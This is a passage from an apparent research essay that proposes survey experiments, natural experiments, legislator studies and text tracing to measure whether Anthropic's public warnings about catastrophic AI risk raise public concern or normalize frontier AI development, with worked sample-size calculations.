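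The company would have to be fictional, since no leading developer has stopped and telling people that Anthropic had would be a lie. A fictional company would also keep people's opinions of Amodei from affecting their answers. But Amodei has a record, so the results might not carry over to him.

### Four questions, and which answers would count

Researchers should ask about danger, permissibility, inevitability and policy separately, because a warning could change people's views on one without changing their views on the others. The table gives possible questions. Each row compares people who read a warning from an executive who keeps building with people who read about a company that keeps building but gives no warning.

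| Belief | Possible question | Result that would support an effect | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | How likely is AI to cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control within 30 years? | Credibility: higher estimates after the warning, and still higher weeks later | A fall, or a change too small to matter |
| Permissibility | If the chance of such a catastrophe were 5%, would it be acceptable for a company to build the system? | Normalization: more people say yes | Fewer people say yes, or the share barely changes |
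| Inevitability | If the United States and China both tried to stop superhuman AI, would somebody build it anyway? | Normalization: more people say yes | Fewer people say yes, or the share barely changes |
| Policy | Should the government be able to block the release of a dangerous model? | Neither effect by itself | Neither effect by itself |

The permissibility question fixes the danger at 5% to separate how much risk people will tolerate from how large they think the risk is. A warning might make someone more willing to tolerate a given risk and also convince them that the risk is larger. If asked only whether building AI is acceptable, that person might give the same answer as before, and the researcher would miss both changes. The simpler question is still worth asking, since voters act on their overall view.

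Separate questions cover permissibility and inevitability so that nobody mistakes resignation for approval. The policy question cannot distinguish the two effects, but it is needed to show whether a change in belief affects policy views.

An existing experiment shows how much acceptance can depend on a developer's apparent care. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine that they worked at a technology company and had come to believe its most advanced model had experiences of its own. When the project was described as having no safeguards, 21% of the public supported it, compared with 42% in the control group. When it was described as having safeguards, 48% supported it, though chance could explain the difference from the control group. The experiment concerned risks to the AI system, but the same kind of question would work for risks to people.

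It would also help to ask respondents what they think most other people accept. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck followed 1,063 people before and after the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports that participants' own opinions did not shift over five months, but that they immediately thought other people had become more supportive. Anthropic's warnings could likewise persuade people who object to frontier AI that society has accepted it, without changing their own views. A survey that asked only about personal opinions would miss this effect, which matters because people who think they are alone in objecting are less likely to protest.

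The questions should also be ones on which agreement can still rise or fall measurably. At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares could record only a small increase, from 93% to 96%, in agreement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, because almost everyone already agreed.

### How many people the experiment needs

Small effects require very large experiments. Suppose half of one group fears a catastrophe, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points in another group, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of people needed in each group is

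(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,360.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Each 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split, and the 0.03 is the difference to be detected.

It is harder to learn whether building weakens an executive's warning more than a scientist's. Suppose that stopping raises the share of readers who fear a catastrophe by 5 points when the speaker is an executive and by 2 points when the speaker is a scientist. Statisticians call the 3-point difference an *interaction*. Its estimate contains random error from four groups instead of two, so detecting it requires twice as many people in each group, about 8,700. That makes about 35,000 people in the four groups, or nearly 44,000 with the silent-company group.

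Some participants will not return for a second survey. In an experiment on election misinformation by Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), 4,385 of 5,432 voters, or 81%, answered again one to three weeks later. At that rate, the AI experiment would need to start with about 10,800 people in each group, or 54,000 altogether. Attari and colleagues paid their main participants $1.50 each in 2017. Paying $1.50 per person for each survey would cost a little under $150,000, before fees and inflation.

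A researcher could survey fewer people by also asking the danger question a week or two beforehand. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required sample roughly in half. Looking only for larger effects would reduce the sample even more, since detecting an interaction of 6 points takes a quarter as many people as detecting one of 3.

A finding of no effect means little without a sample of this size. With groups of 250, about the size used in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a study would reliably detect only differences of at least 12 or 13 points, so it could easily miss a 5-point rise in fear caused by a warning. With 8,700 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 1.5 points, so a result near zero would be good evidence that reading one such warning has almost no effect. The researcher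 should publish the main comparisons and the smallest effect worth caring about before collecting any answers, because a study with four questions and five groups has many chances to find a difference by accident.

### Studying real warnings

Most Americans see a company's warning as a headline or a clip, alongside other people's replies. To measure its effect in those conditions, researchers need data collected around the time of a real warning.

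If a warning appears while a pollster is interviewing people, the pollster can compare those who answered just before it with those who answered just after. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, used this method to study the terrorist attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015. The European Social Survey was interviewing people in France at the time, so the researchers could compare satisfaction with the government before and after the attack.

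Interviewers often finish one area before moving to the next, so the people who answer before and after an event may differ because they live in different places. A poll that contacted a new random sample every day would mostly avoid this problem. With 500 interviews a day, it would reach 3,500 people in the week before an essay and 3,500 in the week after, enough to detect a change of about 3.3 percentage points.

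Muñoz and colleagues also warn about events whose timing somebody chose, such as a scandal that a partisan newspaper saves for the most damaging moment. Amodei chose when to publish his September essay, which appeared a few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. If he chose that time because people were already becoming worried, researchers who compared the weeks before and after would wrongly attribute an existing trend to his essay.

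Anthropic could remove this problem by letting an outside researcher toss a coin to decide which of two weeks an essay appears in. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) describes a similar experiment with 48 mostly small news outlets. The researchers asked groups of outlets to prepare articles on a subject, then chose at random which of two similar weeks the articles would run in. Over the week of publication, the articles added 13,166 social media posts about the policy area, or about 63% of a normal day's volume. A study of Anthropic would also need a poll, because posts measure discussion and not beliefs. It would need many essays too, because each one provides only a single comparison between two weeks.

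If a coin toss decided which of two weeks an Anthropic essay appeared in, comparing the weeks would estimate the effect of publishing it now instead of later. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, point out that a world where an event is postponed at the last minute differs from one where nobody ever planned it. The comparison also could not estimate the effect of three years of warnings, because people in both weeks would already have heard the earlier ones.

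### Interviewing the same people twice

Pope Francis's 2015 letter on climate change is a good test of methods because several research groups studied its effect on Americans. One survey interviewed about 1,000 people in the spring and again in the fall. The share of Catholics who were certain that global warming was happening rose from 31% to 44%, according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves needle on global warming a little* (2015). Without a comparison group, this increase looks like a large effect.

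Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, also used interviews with the same people before and after the letter, but compared Catholics with other Americans. Both groups had become more convinced of global warming, and the letter appeared to have little effect on the factual beliefs of Catholics as a whole. Among people who had doubted global warming, weekly Catholic churchgoers moved further toward accepting it than others did. Churchgoers also became more likely to call it a religious issue. Both results narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison may understate the pope's influence, since the other Americans had heard about his letter as well.

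The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change* describes surveys of 1,381 people the week before the letter and a separate sample of 1,374 two weeks after it. Awareness of the letter was not associated with greater public concern. Conservatives who knew about it were less concerned than those who did not, and conservative Catholics rated the pope as less credible on the subject. A researcher could therefore have reported a large rise, a small rise among churchgoing doubters or no general rise, depending on the study's design.

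To study Anthropic's effect, researchers could interview the same people before and after Amodei publishes an essay, and compare those who regularly follow AI news, the nearest equivalent of churchgoers, with those who don't. They should ask about danger and permissibility separately, as Schonfeld and Winter-Levy did with facts and morals. But people who follow AI news also hear about incidents and resignations, so a larger change in their beliefs could have several causes.

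Interviewing the same people repeatedly can also change their answers. Bertoli and colleagues note that people may repeat their first answers to seem consistent, which would hide a real effect, or may start thinking about a subject because a pollster raised it. Waiting longer between interviews reduces this problem but leaves more time for other events to change opinions. Interviewing some new people after the essay would show whether the panel's answers had become unusual. A later round of interviews would help show whether any effect lasted. YouGov's *Pope's climate change encyclical may have changed* noted that an earlier American government report on rising temperatures had shifted opinion about as much as the pope did, but that its effect soon faded.

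### Differences in what people watch

Researchers can also use scheduling accidents that expose some places to a message more than others. In early 2020, the Fox News host Tucker Carlson warned that COVID-19 was serious, while his fellow host Sean Hannity played it down until March. For *Opinions as Facts*, Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,045 Fox News viewers aged 55 or older. Carlson's viewers started taking precautions, such as washing their hands more often, about three days earlier than other viewers, and Hannity's viewers started about four days later than others.

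Cautious people might prefer Carlson, so Bursztyn and colleagues looked for a reason to watch one host over the other that was unrelated to the virus. People in some places tend to have their televisions on when Hannity's show starts, whatever is showing. Where Fox News is also popular, more of them end up watching him. The researchers used that combination to predict the size of Hannity's audience relative to Carlson's, and found more COVID-19 cases and deaths in places where the prediction was higher.

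A football game could create accidental differences in who sees a warning about AI. If a network broadcasts an interview with Amodei straight after a game, more people will see it in the cities whose teams played. A pollster could compare beliefs there with beliefs in similar cities, provided that football does not change what people think about AI.

The effect would probably be too small to detect. Suppose the game raises the share of adults who see the interview by 5 percentage points, and the interview changes the minds of one viewer in ten. Opinion in the two sets of cities would differ by half a percentage point, and detecting that difference would require surveying about 157,000 people in each set. Web searches or petition signatures would be cheaper to count, but someone may search for Amodei without believing him.

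### Experiments with officials

Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers about AI, which covered 690 local officials. Schiff (2025) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states for *How new issues become polarized*. If researchers split a sample of 129 in half and showed each half a different message, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more.

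Emails can reach far more legislators. Schiff and Schiff emailed state legislators in a randomized experiment and report that messages with a story about AI increased engagement by 30% compared with basic information about the sender (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). They measured engagement by clicks, webinar registrations and attendance, not by beliefs.

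A think tank could adapt this method by sending legislators a fair summary of a warning that both Amodei and an independent scientist had endorsed. Half would receive it with only Amodei's name on it, and half with only the scientist's. Researchers could then check public records to see who sponsored bills on catastrophic risk. If 5% of one group sponsored such bills, the experiment could detect a rise to about 6.5% in the other. To learn whether either version had any effect, researchers would need a third group that received no summary. Legislators talk to each other, so some would hear about the version they had not received, which would make the two groups more alike.

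Officials sometimes act on new information. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, in which mayors changed their beliefs when they learned research findings. Telling mayors about evidence for sending reminder letters to taxpayers made their governments 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy. But reminder letters are simple, and few people object to them. A state legislator who wants to restrict frontier AI has to win over a majority and may face industry opposition, so a similar change of belief should have less effect on the law.

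### Following phrases into speeches and bills

Congress is too small for most experiments, but its members produce an enormous written record. In process tracing, researchers use that record to explain one decision at a time. They could also search thousands of speeches and bills for an essay's language.

Researchers would begin by listing an essay's unusual phrases, such as "country of geniuses in a datacenter," and leaving out any that politicians already used, such as "guardrails." They would then search the record for the remaining phrases and, for comparison, for phrases from essays that other people published in the same week. For state bills, the Consumer Federation of America recommends a database that the Vanderbilt AI Law Lab compiles from legislative records.

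Finding a phrase proves only that it reached the legislator somehow. Someone would have to read each passage to see what the legislator used the phrase to argue. If a senator who had ignored catastrophic risk then cited Amodei to argue that AI could escape human control, that would be evidence of a credibility effect. Citing him to argue that nobody can stop AI would be evidence of normalization.

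Researchers should also record what kind of argument each phrase appears in. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical arguments as especially prominent in American AI policy. If Anthropic's phrases appeared mostly in speeches about beating China, its warnings might be strengthening the case for building AI faster.

### From belief to risk

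Even with a perfect measure of belief, researchers estimating how Anthropic's warnings affect catastrophic risk would still need to find out how much, if at all, the warnings change beliefs, those beliefs change policy, and that policy changes the risk.

Suppose the warnings make an extra 2% of Americans fear a catastrophe, and support for a testing law rises by a sixth as much, or about 0.33 percentage points. That is roughly the ratio in the experiment on AI and electricity. Suppose also that each point of support adds half a percentage point to the chance that the law passes, and that the law would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. The warnings then reduce the risk by about 1 in 60,000, a tiny change that would still matter a great deal if the catastrophe could kill billions of people.

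Now suppose the same warnings also make a halt seem hopeless, which lowers the chance of an international agreement to stop by a tenth of a percentage point. If such an agreement would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, the warnings increase the risk by 1 in 20,000. The harm from this normalization effect would be three times the benefit from the credibility effect. The warnings change the chance of an agreement less than the chance of a testing law, but an agreement would reduce the risk much more. These numbers are invented, and different ones could make the warnings beneficial. A full assessment of Anthropic would also have to include the effects of its products, its safety research and its part in the race.

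The link from belief to policy is weak. Attari and colleagues cite research by Levine and Kline which found that legislators respond far more to organized activists than to public opinion, so a warning that turned a few thousand people into campaigners could matter more than one that slightly worried millions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found, across 14,239 observations, that people's preferences about AI regulation vary with how risky they think AI is, but this does not show that making someone more afraid would change their preferences or the law.

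The evidence linking policy to risk is weaker still. Nobody can observe the same century under different laws, so estimates depend on expert judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants thought that practical safety measures would make AI's harms less severe, but still put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5% for all 24 kinds of risk they considered. Catastrophes included events with a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the answers don't measure how much any law would reduce the chance of extinction.

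If reasonable guesses about a law's effect on risk range from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, the final estimate can vary thirtyfold even when the effect on belief is known exactly. Measuring belief more precisely would hardly narrow that range, but it could show that one of the effects is close to zero or the opposite of what people assume, which later steps in the calculation could not correct.
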